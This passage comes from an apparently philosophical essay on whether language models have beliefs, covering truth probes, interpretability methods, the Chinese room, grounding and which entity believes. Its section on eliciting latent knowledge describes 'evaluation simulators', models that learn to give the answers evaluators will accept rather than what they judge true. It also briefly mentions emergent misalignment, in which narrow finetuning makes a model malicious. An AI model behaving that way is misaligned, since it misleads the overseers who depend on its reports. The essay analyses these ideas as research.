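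Herrmann and Levinstein prefer to require that a model's beliefs be accurate, not just reasonable given its training, because accuracy is easier to test. Requiring only reasonableness might seem fairer, because a developer could train a model on nothing but lies. Herrmann and Levinstein allow that this standard may suit a model trained on specially chosen text. The cake model is an example. A probe that classified 450°F as false would be right about ovens but could be wrong about what the model believes.

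In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell relied on accuracy alone. They trained probes on labelled statements and got high scores, but their statements contained no negations. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". On a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, depending on the layer and the training method, where guessing would give about 50%. Some of the probes had even been trained on other negated sentences.

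The probes had evidently found a feature that correlates with truth in simple sentences but stops doing so when "not" is added. The feature might have been whether the words in a sentence usually appear together, as "Paris", "capital" and "France" do. The coherence condition excludes such features. It requires the decoded beliefs to be roughly consistent, to stay the same when researchers reword a sentence without changing its meaning, and to extend to combinations of sentences. If a probe classifies "Paris is in France" as true, it should classify "Paris is not in France" as false. It should also classify "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup" the same way.

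Collin Burns and colleagues had already tried to find beliefs through coherence, without telling the probe which statements were true. They gave the model each question twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and trained the probe to make the following quantity as small as possible:

(p<sub>yes</sub> + p<sub>no</sub> − 1)<sup>2</sup> + min(p<sub>yes</sub>, p<sub>no</sub>)<sup>2</sup>

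Here p<sub>yes</sub> and p<sub>no</sub> are the probe's outputs for the two versions. The first term penalises outputs that don't add up to 1. The second penalises a probe that avoids contradiction by giving 0.5 to everything. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.1 give a total of 0.01, while two outputs of 0.5 give 0.25.

An advantage of this method is that nobody needs to know the answers. We don't know whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is odd or even, but we know that it is one or the other. But outputs of 0.1 and 0.9 also give 0.01, so the formula can't distinguish a representation of truth from one of falsehood. Many other properties also belong to exactly one answer in each pair, such as being what most Westerners believe. Levinstein and Herrmann found that these probes also failed on sentences with negations. Coherence alone would even allow the Sherlock Holmes representation, so accuracy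 is needed too.

### Uniformity

Uniformity requires one method of decoding to work on every subject. If a probe trained on statements about numbers fails on other subjects, it may have found a representation of size rather than truth. Uniformity would also make a probe useful, because researchers want to know what a model believes about questions whose answers they don't know. They can't check the probe's accuracy on those questions, so they need a reason to expect it to work on them.

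A probe trained on one subject could fail on another even if the model distinguishes truth from falsehood in both. In the model with two activations per token, for example, the first might be high for true statements about cities and the second for true statements about plants. A probe trained on cities would then use only the first activation and would be useless on plants.

Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found something like this in 2023. The direction in the activations that separated true from false differed even between positive and negated statements about cities. One of their explanations was that models represent the truth of various types of statement without a single feature for truth. Herrmann and Levinstein count this as weak evidence against uniformity. They add that better methods might reveal a pattern in where each type of truth appears, and a probe that used that pattern could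 then be uniform.

A model probably doesn't need uniformity to have beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein describe the condition as pragmatic, and grant that a model that tracks truth piecemeal would have beliefs in some sense. Fodor's theory doesn't require a general mark for truth either. If the Othello model uses a state meaning "e4 is black" whenever it chooses a move, that state might already have the role of a belief. So if a model lacks uniformity, researchers can't read its beliefs with one probe, but it may still have them.

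### Information that a model doesn't use

A probe can be accurate, coherent and uniform and still decode information that the model does not use. Suppose the Othello model's activations only recorded the moves so far. A powerful enough probe could learn the rules during its own training, apply them to the moves and output the correct board, even if the model had never computed the board itself. Similarly, a probe for truth could use information in the activations to work out whether a statement is true, even if the model had not done so.

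The condition of use requires the model to use the representation, in a way appropriate to belief, to determine what it writes. Researchers test for this by intervening on the representation. Li and colleagues changed the activations that their probes associated with a black disc on a square to those for a white disc, and the model's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. This is good evidence that the model was using the information.

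Marks and Tegmark subtracted a model's average activations for false statements from its average for true ones to get a direction. Shifting the model's activations along this direction made it label true statements as false and false ones as true. But a state that affected only the answers to true-or-false questions would be too narrow to count as a belief. It would resemble the tacit knowledge of grammar that Stich called subdoxastic.

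Herrmann and Levinstein suggest a better kind of test. In one example, a model has to choose an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple to take out in the rain. If researchers push the activations for "Umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity, the model might choose the newspaper instead. If they do the same to "75 is bigger than 50", the model might recommend a $75 record player over a $50 one because it is "cheaper". The specific answer matters because any large enough change to the activations could make a model perform worse, but someone who wanted to stay dry and had stopped believing that umbrellas help would choose the newspaper rather than the apple.

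Testing whether a model uses a representation is still harder for truth than for grammar. If researchers change a representation of "people" from plural to singular, "is" should become more likely than "are" as the next word. But the effect that changing a belief should have also depends on whether the model's goal is to inform people or deceive them.

A representation of what most people accept might pass all four tests as a false positive. It would be useful to a model that predicts human writing, and it would usually be accurate, fairly coherent and available on every subject. Researchers can distinguish it from a representation of truth by using popular misconceptions, such as the claim that people use only 10% of their brains, but the two will coincide on most of the facts in training sets.

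### Methods since the early probes

Newer methods depend less on guessing in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each list of activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers then examine what each feature responds to. An activation oracle is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in English. As with powerful probes, a correct answer may reflect what the oracle itself has learned rather than what the activations encode.

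Circuit tracing follows a chain of features from a model's input to its output. Goldstein and Levinstein cite work on Claude 3.5 Haiku in which the model combined separately stored facts to reach an answer. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas before answering "Austin". When researchers replaced these with features for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". They also found that the same central features served English, French and Chinese. These results go beyond a probe's correlation with truth because they show one piece of information combining with another to produce a conclusion, as inferential integration requires.

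They don't show how widely the model uses each piece of information. In 2026, Goldstein and Levinstein still consider it unsettled whether models have a general internal marker of truth that guides their output. Even a probe that detects truth reliably may not isolate belief, since Slocum and colleagues' probe also classified false claims as true in models that were only following a prompt.

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that methods for matching internal states to beliefs and desires are too fragile, and that researchers should start from behaviour. The history of truth probes supports the criticism of fragility. But behavioural and internal methods are less opposed than their argument suggests, because every test of whether a model uses a representation ends by checking what the model does. Internal methods can also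 show whether one state or many separate habits produce a model's consistent decisions, which Smolin and Wilder's predictions left open.

A July 2026 paper by Wes Gurnee and colleagues is about verbalizable representations, which are internal states that a model can put into words. These are promising candidates for beliefs because a model that can report something can usually also reason about it in writing. But a model that can report a state may not be able to use it for every purpose. Researchers could test this by altering a state that represents one drug as safer than another, then checking whether the leaflets the model writes and the stock it orders change to match.

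### Logging a model's thoughts

Chalmers calls his programme propositional interpretability. It aims to go beyond finding individual beliefs and explain what a system does in terms of its attitudes to propositions. Most work on interpreting networks identifies concepts, which isn't enough to identify propositions. If features for "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system might be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Even knowing the full proposition doesn't show whether the system believes it, wants it to be true or is only supposing it.

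His central challenge is "thought logging", building a system that lists another system's attitudes as they change. A chess program's log might include the goal of winning, a credence of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. A fuller log would also give the program's reasons for each attitude and the mechanisms behind it.

A complete log of a system's attitudes may be impossible, because a system with one belief arguably also has endless trivial ones that follow from it. Chalmers suggests logging only active judgements, or only the most important attitudes, or letting users search for the ones they want. A more serious difficulty is that nobody has a full theory of which computational states amount to which attitudes. He hopes partial theories will do, and that work on AI will help improve them. Most existing theories are based on information, which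 concerns what causes a state, or on use, which concerns what the state causes. He doubts either is enough by itself, because information works well for perception but badly for abstract ideas such as democracy, and use often leaves several interpretations open.

Existing methods also fall short in practice. In causal tracing, researchers give a model a text such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", scramble the activations for "The Eiffel Tower" so that the model no longer answers "Paris", and then restore the original activations in one place at a time to find which places bring the answer back. Kevin Meng and colleagues used this to find the layers that mattered most, then edited them so that the model's outputs located the tower in Rome. The edited model also generated advice to fly to Rome to see it. But given "Rome has a tower called", it didn't continue with "the Eiffel Tower". Causal tracing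 also handles only one fact at a time, so it can't reveal a belief that nobody thought to look for.

Jiahai Feng and colleagues came closer to logging what a model represents. They trained one probe to detect names, another to detect countries and a third to detect which name goes with which country. When a name and a country go together, their activations share values in a particular part. After a model has processed a text about several people, the combined probes can list who lives where, including pairs that the researchers hadn't specified in advance. But the method covers only the kinds of fact that someone has built probes for.

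Such a list also omits the model's attitude to each entry, such as belief or supposition. A model that reads "Greg lives in Italy" in a novel has to keep track of where Greg lives to follow the plot, just as it would if it read the sentence in a letter from Greg. A probe could well produce the same entry for both. To record a belief rather than a supposition, researchers would have to find what differs between the two cases and show that it affects what the model does next, such as whether it looks for Greg's address in Italy.

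### What rewarding answers can't guarantee

Probes would matter less if developers could train models to say what they believe. Paul Christiano and colleagues named this problem "eliciting latent knowledge" in 2021. It is hardest when a model knows things its developers can't check. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that a certain kind of training isn't guaranteed to solve it.

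Friedl and colleagues distinguish truthful answers, which are true, from honest ones, which report whatever the model considers most probable. A football referee who trusts a linesman's mistaken signal is honest but not truthful. For a capable enough model with enough information, the two coincide, so developers can encourage honesty by rewarding true answers. But evaluators can only reward answers they think are true, so a model might learn to give the answers they would accept. Friedl and colleagues call such a model an evaluation simulator.

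Suppose a model has to say whether pieces of code are correct, and an engineer marks its answers. Five pieces out of 100 contain a subtle kind of bug that the engineer always misses. A model that detects and reports every bug will get 95 marks, while a model that predicts the engineer's verdicts will get 100. According to the first theorem, if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the model can learn to predict, as in this case, every model that does as well as possible is an evaluation simulator.

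Now suppose that none of the code used in training contains the subtle bug. Both models get 100 marks, and they differ only when someone later gives them code that contains it. By the second theorem, if the training method does not favor one model over another when they perform equally well, training may produce the evaluation simulator instead of the honest model, even though every mark in training was right.

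The theorems are narrower than the paper's title. They show that certain kinds of training can't guarantee an honest model, not that training can't produce one. The second theorem wouldn't apply to a method that favoured honest models for some other reason, perhaps because they were simpler. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the model and its developers divide the world into the same variables and that every question clearly refers to one of them. A model with very different concepts might have no belief that matches the question. The proofs also don't provide evidence that real systems have beliefs, because they represent the model's beliefs as a causal model of its environment from the start.

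The results concern training that depends only on a model's behaviour, and Friedl and colleagues leave feedback from the model's internals to future work. A truth probe could supply such feedback, but only if it detected what the model believes. If researchers trained the probe on statements that people can check, a representation of what the evaluator would say might fit the labels just as well. Rewarding answers that matched the probe's output would then produce the evaluation simulator again.

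## Grounding, understanding and consciousness as further requirements

The criteria so far are stable answers, use of information wherever it is relevant, responsiveness to evidence, and internal states that researchers can identify as the cause of this behavior. Some philosophers would deny that a model believes anything even if it met all of them. They hold that belief also requires understanding, contact with the world or consciousness, and that a system could lack these however well it performed.

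### The Chinese room

In the 1970s, Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about simple stories. In a typical story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt, and he storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate it, but a program with stored information about restaurants could answer that he didn't. Some researchers claimed that such programs literally understood the stories. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle tried to show that the programs understood nothing.

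Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined sitting in a locked room with three batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. The batches contain background information, a story and some questions, but he doesn't know this. The rules tell him which symbols to hand back, and they identify symbols only by their shapes. With good enough rules, his answers would be as good as a native speaker's, yet he wouldn't understand a word of the story. *The Chinese Room Argument*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, puts the reasoning roughly like this:

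1. If running the right program were enough for understanding Chinese, anything that ran it would understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run the program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore, running the program isn't enough.

Searle means the Chinese Room argument to cover beliefs as well, because beliefs have intentionality, the property of being about something. To the man in the room, the symbols aren't about hamburgers or anything else. Searle says that a computer's symbols have meaning only for the people who program and use it. He thinks we speak metaphorically when we say that an automatic door "knows" when to open, and that the metaphor comes naturally because tools serve our purposes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* describes a computer's apparent understanding, on Searle's view, as "just as-if". Searle thinks real intentionality has to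 be intrinsic to the system, because otherwise anyone could decide to treat a hurricane as having a mind.

For Searle, McCarthy's thermostat has only "as if" intentionality. He asks what it would take for a piece of metal on the wall to have real beliefs, which can be strong or weak, nervous or secure. He acknowledges that he is asserting rather than arguing that any theory on which thermostats have beliefs is false. Dennett has no reason to accept this assertion, since he places the thermostat at the bottom of a scale of believers.

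The Chinese room argument would apply to a language model with little change, since a person with enough time could do all its calculations by hand. Searle also argues that making a program more like a brain wouldn't make it understand. He imagines a man who simulates every nerve connection in a Chinese speaker's brain by opening and closing valves in a system of water pipes, and says that neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese. Searle accepts that machines can think, since he calls the brain a machine. He allows that something made of other materials could also have beliefs if it had the same causal powers as a brain, but he denies that a program could provide those powers.

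### Who would do the understanding

According to the systems reply, the man in the room is only one component, like a computer's processor, and the whole system, including the rules and his notes, understands Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room. He would then contain the whole system, Searle argues, but he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

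Even if Searle doesn't understand Chinese, it doesn't follow that nothing in him does. Jack Copeland points out that parts of our brains may solve equations that help us catch a cricket ball, even if we couldn't solve them ourselves. David Cole suggests asking the room more personal questions in Chinese, such as what it had for breakfast or what it thinks of Mao. The answers wouldn't describe Searle's breakfast or his opinions. Cole argues that if anyone understands the questions, it is a mind that the program creates, distinct from the man who carries out its steps. He also imagines that each of his own neurons is conscious. Since none of them understands English, the neurons might wrongly think it absurd that together they do.

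Searle replies that the only reason to believe in this second mind is that the answers are good, and whether good answers are enough is the question in dispute. He adds that his stomach also processes information under some description, so the systems reply might give it a mind too. The stomach is a poor comparison, because nobody could interpret what it does as answering questions about hamburgers. But he is right that the systems reply doesn't show that the room understands anything, only that the man's ignorance doesn't settle whether the room understands. The thought experiment therefore leaves open whether running a program could be enough for belief.

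Proponents of the robot reply concede more to Searle. Most people know what a hamburger is because they have seen, cooked or eaten one, and the man in the room has no such connection between hamburgers and the Chinese word for them. Proponents therefore suggest that a computer might understand if it controlled a robot with a camera and arms. Searle responds by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives come from the camera, and some of those he hands back move the robot's legs, but he knows none of this and is still only matching shapes.

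This answer has the same weakness as his answer to the systems reply. A neuron in the visual part of your brain doesn't know that its signals began in your eyes, but you can still see. Several theories of content hold that causal connections to hamburgers help give a symbol its meaning. If those theories are right, the connections can do this even if no one inside the robot knows about them.

Searle grants that if a robot behaved just like a person, it would be rational to attribute beliefs to it as long as we knew nothing more about it. He thinks we should stop doing so once we learn that a program accounts for the behaviour. On his view, a text-only model, a model with a camera and a robot are all in the same position, because none gets beliefs from its program. Someone who accepts the robot reply will think that a camera and arms make a great difference.

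### Checking words against the world

Stevan Harnad called the worry behind the robot reply the grounding problem. As Millière and Buckner explain it, you can't learn what words mean from a dictionary alone, because each definition only leads to more words. A model trained only on text seems to have the same problem.

Shanahan makes a related demand but accepts that a system built on a language model could have beliefs. He imagines Alice asking a man called Bob and a simple chatbot which country is south of Rwanda. Both say Burundi. Bob can look at a map, ask somebody else or argue the point with Alice. The bare model inside the chatbot only predicts tokens and has nothing outside the text to check its words against. At most, it knows that "Burundi" is likely to follow certain other words. Shanahan thinks it is a serious mistake to confuse this with knowing the geography. A word can be likely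 to come next even when the resulting phrase states no fact that anyone could know, as with "little" after "Twinkle, twinkle".

He claims that nothing counts as a belief about the world unless the believer has a general ability to update its beliefs using evidence from that world, though it doesn't have to check every belief. He also claims that the internal mechanisms of a bare model can't be sensitive to truth, which goes too far. The Othello model's activations tracked the real position of the discs, and the model used them to choose its moves. However, a list of Othello moves completely determines the board, whereas old text can't determine whether the pot in someone's kitchen is full of water right now.

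Shanahan doubts that finetuning on human ratings makes much difference, because the model still predicts words, now with a bias towards those that raters would approve of. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière disagree. In their view, as Millière and Buckner report it, raters who reward factual accuracy can give a model's states the function of representing the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that a model doesn't need a camera or a body to represent the world, and that having them wouldn't be enough. Ratings do carry some information about the world into the weights, because a rater who checks a map will prefer "Burundi" as the name of the country south of Rwanda. This may explain how a model's states can be about Burundi, but since the rater does the checking, it doesn't show that the model has the ability to find things out that Shanahan asks for.

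### From the bare model to the robot

In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan says he meant his earlier paper as advice about when to use the word "belief", but readers mistook it for a claim about what language models really are. He thinks the word originally applies to situations where someone finds something out and changes what they say and do. For example, you ask someone whether a pot is full, and they walk over, look inside and tell you. The closer a system comes to being able to do this, the fewer caveats the word needs. The table lists his steps, and its last column extends the pot example.

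| System | What it adds | How it could find out about the pot |
|---|---|---|
| Bare model | Nothing beyond predicting tokens | It couldn't |
| Simple chatbot | Conversation with a user | Ask the user |
| Model that accepts images | Visual input | Examine a photo of the pot |
| Model with tools | Web searches, running programs | Read a water sensor, if someone had connected one |
| Robot | A camera and a body | Go over and look |

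In the 2022 paper, Shanahan was more guarded about the later steps. A model that labels a picture "dog" may be responding to a kennel in the picture, so adding images doesn't guarantee that its words are connected to the right things. He also discussed SayCan, a robot that could deal with a spilled drink. A language model scored possible actions, such as finding a sponge, for how useful they would be, and a separate module used the robot's sensors to score how feasible each was at that moment. Shanahan advised as much caution in attributing beliefs to such systems as to disembodied ones, partly because SayCan's language model had learned language only from text and not by doing things with people.

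The requirement can't be that a believer can go and look now. A paralysed person who can't reach the pot still has beliefs about it, and Schwitzgebel says that paralysis excuses the missing behaviour. This excuse applies less clearly to a text-only model. The model might well check the pot if someone gave it a camera, but it would need new parts and probably new training, whereas the paralysed person already knows how to look.

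Some of Shanahan's premises no longer hold for widely used systems. Many chatbots accept images, search the web and run programs. Goldstein and Levinstein describe coding agents that write and test software, and change their plans when a test fails. If such an agent concludes that a fault is in a particular file, it can edit the file and run the test again. Running the test is closer to looking in the pot than a web search is, because a search returns more text that people have written, while nobody has written down the test's result in advance.

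Other premises still hold, including that models learn most of their language from text rather than from shared activities. Shanahan also thought that talk of belief would be more compelling for a system that regularly consulted reliable websites and edited its own weights to match. A chatbot that searches the web usually just adds the results to its context, so the correction lasts only as long as the conversation. By Shanahan's standard, then, belief fits current agents much better than the bare model, and fits them best on subjects they can investigate themselves.

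### The octopus and the catapult

In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text would fail a sensitive enough test of intelligence. In their thought experiment, two people on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A hyperintelligent octopus listens in and, although it has never seen the islands, learns the patterns well enough to imitate one of them. When the other person invents a catapult, Bender and Koller argue, the octopus can't understand what it is or predict how it will work, because it has no way to connect the word to the object.

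This argument differs in kind from Searle's, in which the room passes every test but still understands nothing. The octopus is supposed to fail. So if a text-only model could read about a new device and correctly predict the effect of changing one of its parts, this would count against Bender and Koller's argument but not against Searle's.

Goldstein and Levinstein have no firm view on whether the octopus can represent the catapult. The octopus carries information about the catapult, since it can predict what the two people will say, but it is less clear whether it has an internal model of one. Still, they see no reason why it couldn't form hypotheses about what lies behind the messages, much as scientists inferred the existence of things too small to see. They cite a 2024 experiment by Adam Shai and colleagues, who trained networks only on sequences generated by a hidden process. The networks'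 activations came to match the probabilities an ideal observer would assign to the process's hidden states.

The experiment shows that learning to predict a sequence can produce a representation of what generates it, which undermines the claim that a text-only system could never represent anything beyond its text. The hidden processes were far simpler than the real world, so the experiment doesn't show how much of that world a model can recover from text. Goldstein and Levinstein also call the argument against text-only systems fragile because, even if it succeeds, it doesn't apply to models such as GPT-4o and Gemini, which process words and images together.

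Some philosophers propose a less demanding way for a text-only model's words to refer to things such as catapults. Saul Kripke argued that people can use a name to refer to someone they know almost nothing about, because they picked it up from other speakers in a chain that leads back to that person. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen suggest that a language model's words might refer to things in the same way, provided that the model counts as a member of the linguistic community. Its sentences would then be about things, but the model wouldn't necessarily have beliefs, since a printed encyclopedia's sentences are also about things and the encyclopedia has no beliefs.

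### Consciousness

Searle later said that his argument was about consciousness as well as intentionality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the original argument doesn't directly support this, and that one could separate the two. A program might produce understanding without conscious experience, and a robot might have the consciousness and beliefs of a dog without understanding any language.

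One reason to connect belief with consciousness is Stich's point that people can normally call their beliefs to mind. Another, from Schwitzgebel, is that we care what people believe partly because we care about their inner lives. If your new boyfriend wears plaid dungarees, you may want to know what your friend is privately thinking about them, even if she will never say it. Suppose she acts in every way as if she finds them hideous, but the sight of them fills her with delight, or makes her hear a trumpet and feel nothing else. Most people would then hesitate to say she believes they are hideous.

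This example shows that the wrong experiences can count against a belief, but not that having no experiences at all would rule belief out. A philosophical "zombie" is an imaginary being that behaves just like a person but experiences nothing, and Schwitzgebel says that people's intuitions about whether it has beliefs probably differ.

Human beliefs don't always come with conscious experiences. Someone in a dreamless sleep still believes that Paris is the capital of France. A man who drops every hobby his brother takes up may believe that his brother is more talented than he is, even if he has never consciously thought so and would sincerely deny it. If these are real beliefs, a person can hold a belief without being conscious of it at the time, and perhaps without ever being conscious of it.

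A defender can weaken the requirement so that only the believer has to be capable of consciousness. The sleeper and the jealous brother both meet this weaker requirement. Schwitzgebel's theory fits the sleeper well, because she would be surprised if she woke up and read that the capital had moved to Lyon. The brother has only some of the right dispositions, so Schwitzgebel could treat him like Geraldine, as someone in between believing and not believing. But if an unconscious state can guide the brother's choices for years and count as a belief, the defender needs to explain why the same kind of state couldn't be a belief in a system that is never conscious, and the fact that the brother is conscious of other things isn't enough to explain it.

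Schwitzgebel counts a system with the right behaviour but no experiences as an in-between case of belief, so he doesn't treat consciousness as an absolute requirement. He has no strong objection to a theory based on behaviour alone, since people often care more about what others do than about what they feel. He thinks insisting on consciousness may soon seem old-fashioned. Meanwhile, people who disagree about this requirement can use his term "belief*".

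If belief requires consciousness, a camera or a body matters only if it helps to make the system conscious. Harnad thinks that conscious feeling depends on sensory connections to the world. A theory based on behaviour might instead require bodily action, in which case a robot could have beliefs but a text-only model could not, or it might accept language use as enough, in which case both could. A nursing robot might go to the drawer where the pills used to be because nobody told it that they had moved. Researchers can find out where it will look, what it will say when the drawer is empty and which internal states produce this behaviour. If belief requires consciousness, they would also have to find out whether the robot is conscious before they could say that it believed the pills were there.

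## Whether the model, the instance or the character believes

Suppose two nursing robots on the same ward run on the same language model. A nurse tells one of them that she has moved the pills from a drawer to a cupboard. That robot goes to the cupboard, and the other goes to the drawer. If the model is the believer, it seems to believe that the pills are in both places. If each robot has its own beliefs, one is right and the other is mistaken.

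This question arises for every criterion for belief, because each has to apply to something in particular. An interpreter needs to know whose behaviour to predict. Two people who disagree about where the pills are may both be rational, but one person who holds both beliefs is not. Credences of 0.6 in a claim and 0.6 in its negation guarantee a loss only if the same bettor has both. A belief also has to combine with the believer's other states, so we need to know which states those are.

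The main candidates are:

- the model, meaning the trained weights, which are the same in every conversation;
- an instance, meaning the model running on one particular text;
- a character that the model plays, such as a helpful assistant;
- a larger system that includes the model and other things, such as saved notes and search tools.

### One model on the motion of the Earth

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, point out that a model can say that the Earth orbits the Sun and then deny it when it plays Aristotle. This could happen across two conversations. In one, a student asks for help with her homework, and the model tells her that the Earth orbits the Sun. In the other, a theatre director asks it to play Aristotle, and it tells him that the Earth stands still.

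| Candidate | Talking to the student | Talking to the director |
|---|---|---|
| Model | It believes that the Earth orbits the Sun | It is pretending, or it contradicts itself |
| Instance | One instance believes that the Earth orbits the Sun | Another instance is pretending, or it disagrees with the first |
| Character | The assistant believes that the Earth orbits the Sun | Aristotle believes that the Earth stands still |
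| Larger system | It believes that the Earth orbits the Sun if it relies on this elsewhere | It is pretending, unless it also relies on what it said here |

A model playing a character might deny that the Earth orbits the Sun. The director could find out whether the model or the instance is pretending by stopping the scene and asking for the real answer. If the reply is that the Earth orbits the Sun, the earlier denial can be excused as role-play. Both statements can be sincere without conflict only if the character is the believer.

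Which beliefs to attribute to the larger system depends on what connects the two conversations. Suppose the student and the director share an account, and the program saves notes from each conversation for later ones. If it records that the director is rehearsing a play, it can respond sensibly to both of them. If it records that the Earth stands still and repeats this to the next student, the system has acquired a false belief. If nothing connects the conversations, they don't belong to a larger system.

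### Role play without an actor

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, attribute beliefs only to characters, and even then only as part of a performance. They describe a chatbot built from a model that has only been pretrained. Before the user's first message, the program inserts a hidden introduction that presents the text as a conversation with, for example, a helpful assistant. The most likely continuation is what such an assistant would say, so the model generates that. The user's messages add to the description and can turn the character into something quite different.

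Shanahan and colleagues compare the model to an improviser rather than an actor with a script, because it doesn't settle on one character in advance. They illustrate this with a game of 20 questions, in which a user asks a chatbot to think of an object, asks it some yes-or-no questions, then gives up and asks what the object was. If the chatbot generates that last answer again, it may name a different object that also fits all its earlier replies, which shows that it never settled on one object. The conversation so far likewise leaves many characters open, and each new sentence rules some out. They admit that a chatbot could avoid the problem in 20 questions by writing down an object where the user can't see it. Models that reason before they answer can do this.

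Shanahan and colleagues use the term "simulator" for the model together with the program that samples from it and the user interface, and they deny that the simulator has any beliefs or goals of its own. Suppose that a model's training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup, and it says that France are the world champions. We would call a person who said this sincerely mistaken. Shanahan and colleagues say instead that the chatbot is playing someone truthful, and that a knowledgeable person in 2018 would have believed this about France. They can still distinguish this from making things up, because a chatbot that is doing that will give quite different answers if you regenerate its reply several times, while one with wrong information in its weights will keep saying France.

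A dispositionalist would treat that stability as evidence of a belief, so the two sides may agree about what the chatbot will do and disagree only about whether to call it belief. The account also describes models without posttraining. Shanahan and colleagues say that finetuning may break down the distinction between the simulator and its characters, and developers now use extensive posttraining to make chatbots play one particular character.

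### Following the conversation

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers tries to identify the user's conversation partner, to which he attributes quasi-beliefs. According to *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026), he wants it to be a single system that receives the user's messages, produces the replies and lasts through the conversation. It should also have coherent beliefs and desires that match those it appears to have.

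He rejects the model because it is an abstract object that doesn't change during a conversation and behaves too differently in different contexts. He rejects hardware because a server in New York may handle one message and a server in Texas the next, while a single chip can handle many conversations at once. A virtual instance, which is the model's activity in one conversation on whatever hardware runs it, avoids these problems. But some chatbots switch models during a conversation, for example to pass a hard question to a model that reasons for longer, and the user still seems to be talking to the same thing.

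Chalmers therefore prefers what he calls a thread, a series of instances that each take over the conversation history from the one before. He treats this history as a kind of memory, and compares threads to the separate work and home selves of the characters in the television series *Severance*. On this view, two threads can share a model just as two selves can share a body, so the student and the director in the earlier example would be talking to different things.

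Congdon objects that a user can immediately reverse a chatbot's apparent beliefs by telling it to act as a villain, even though the thread continues. He suggests that threads, if they exist at all, exist separately for each token. But a believer that lasted for one token could hardly use a belief to write a sentence, let alone reach a conclusion. It is simpler to say that the thread is pretending, at least if it drops the villain's opinions when the user asks.

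### Plans and personas

Beckmann and Butlin argue that when a chatbot switches models, one mind replaces another. As a model processes each token, it stores some of the results, and components called attention heads retrieve them for later tokens. Llama 3 70B stores 8 sets of results per token in each of its 80 layers, so at the 101st token it can draw on 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 separate streams of information about the 100 earlier tokens. This is much more information than the text contains, which counts against Jonathan Birch's argument that only the transcript connects one step of a conversation to the next, and that this is too little for any lasting mind.

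Switching models partway through a response can lose information held in the first model's internal states. When a user asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude represented the word "rabbit" before it began to write, then produced a line about a starving rabbit. If another model had taken over after the first two words, it would have received those words but not the plan, and might have ended the line with "habit". If the same model continues on a different server, it can rebuild almost exactly the same states from the text.

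This argument is good for plans but weaker for beliefs that already appear in the conversation. If the nurse has written that the pills are in the cupboard, any competent model that takes over will use that information. Switching models matters more for beliefs that come from the weights, since one model's weights may contain the fact that two drugs interact when the other's don't.

Beckmann and Butlin also think personas may determine where one mind ends and another begins. They define a persona as a stable set of dispositions that a model can return to, such as those of the helpful assistant. Another persona appears in emergent misalignment, where finetuning a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes it malicious on unrelated subjects. A third possible example is "Aura", Chalmers's name for the sort of character that claims to be conscious after long conversations with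 a user.

In a small experiment, Beckmann and Butlin had Qwen 3 32B process a conversation with the persona Aura. They then altered the states the model had stored for Aura's replies, without changing the text. When they asked the model ten times who it was, it always called itself a "ghost in the machine" with the original states and a "language model" with the altered ones. This suggests that a persona persists partly through a model's stored states, though they call the result preliminary.

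They end up with three candidates and don't choose between them:

- The virtual instance has all the memories of a conversation, but its values may change completely if a user pushes it into another persona.
- A persona within one instance is more coherent, but if the persona changes halfway through, the new mind starts with access to the old one's memories.
- A persona across all of a model's conversations explains why a user who lost her account might feel that she had found Aura again, but no memories connect those conversations.

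The last candidate can also have contradictory beliefs. One user might tell Aura about a recent event while another gives it a conflicting account. Beckmann and Butlin compare this to a person who believes different things at different times. But a person who changes her mind can usually remember her old opinion and compare it with the new one. The two Auras have no way to notice their disagreement, so they are more like two people with the same personality.

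They say Darwin is only a shallow role, not a persona in their sense, and the same presumably applies to Aristotle. On their persona views, the assistant would therefore be the believer in both earlier conversations.

### Reasoning that branches

Instances of one model can also reach different conclusions from the same facts. Smolin and Wilder tested this with Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, using the same three subjects as in their main test. In each case, they asked a model to reason about a question, such as how likely a certain player was to be the werewolf, and sampled five separate pieces of reasoning. They then asked for a probability five times after each piece. With 30 cases per subject, they collected 750 answers from each model on each subject.

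They then measured how much of the variation in the answers about a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. This share is the intraclass correlation:

ICC = σ<sub>b</sub><sup>2</sup> / (σ<sub>b</sub><sup>2</sup> + σ<sub>w</sub><sup>2</sup>)

Here σ<sub>b</sub><sup>2</sup> is the variance of the average answer across pieces of reasoning, and σ<sub>w</sub><sup>2</sup> is the variance among answers that follow the same piece. Suppose the answers average 30% after one piece and 50% after another. Each average is 10 percentage points from the overall average of 40%, so σ<sub>b</sub><sup>2</sup> is 0.1<sup>2</sup>, or 0.01. If individual answers also typically differ from the average for their piece by 10 points, σ<sub>w</sub><sup>2</sup> is also 0.01 and the ICC is 0.5.

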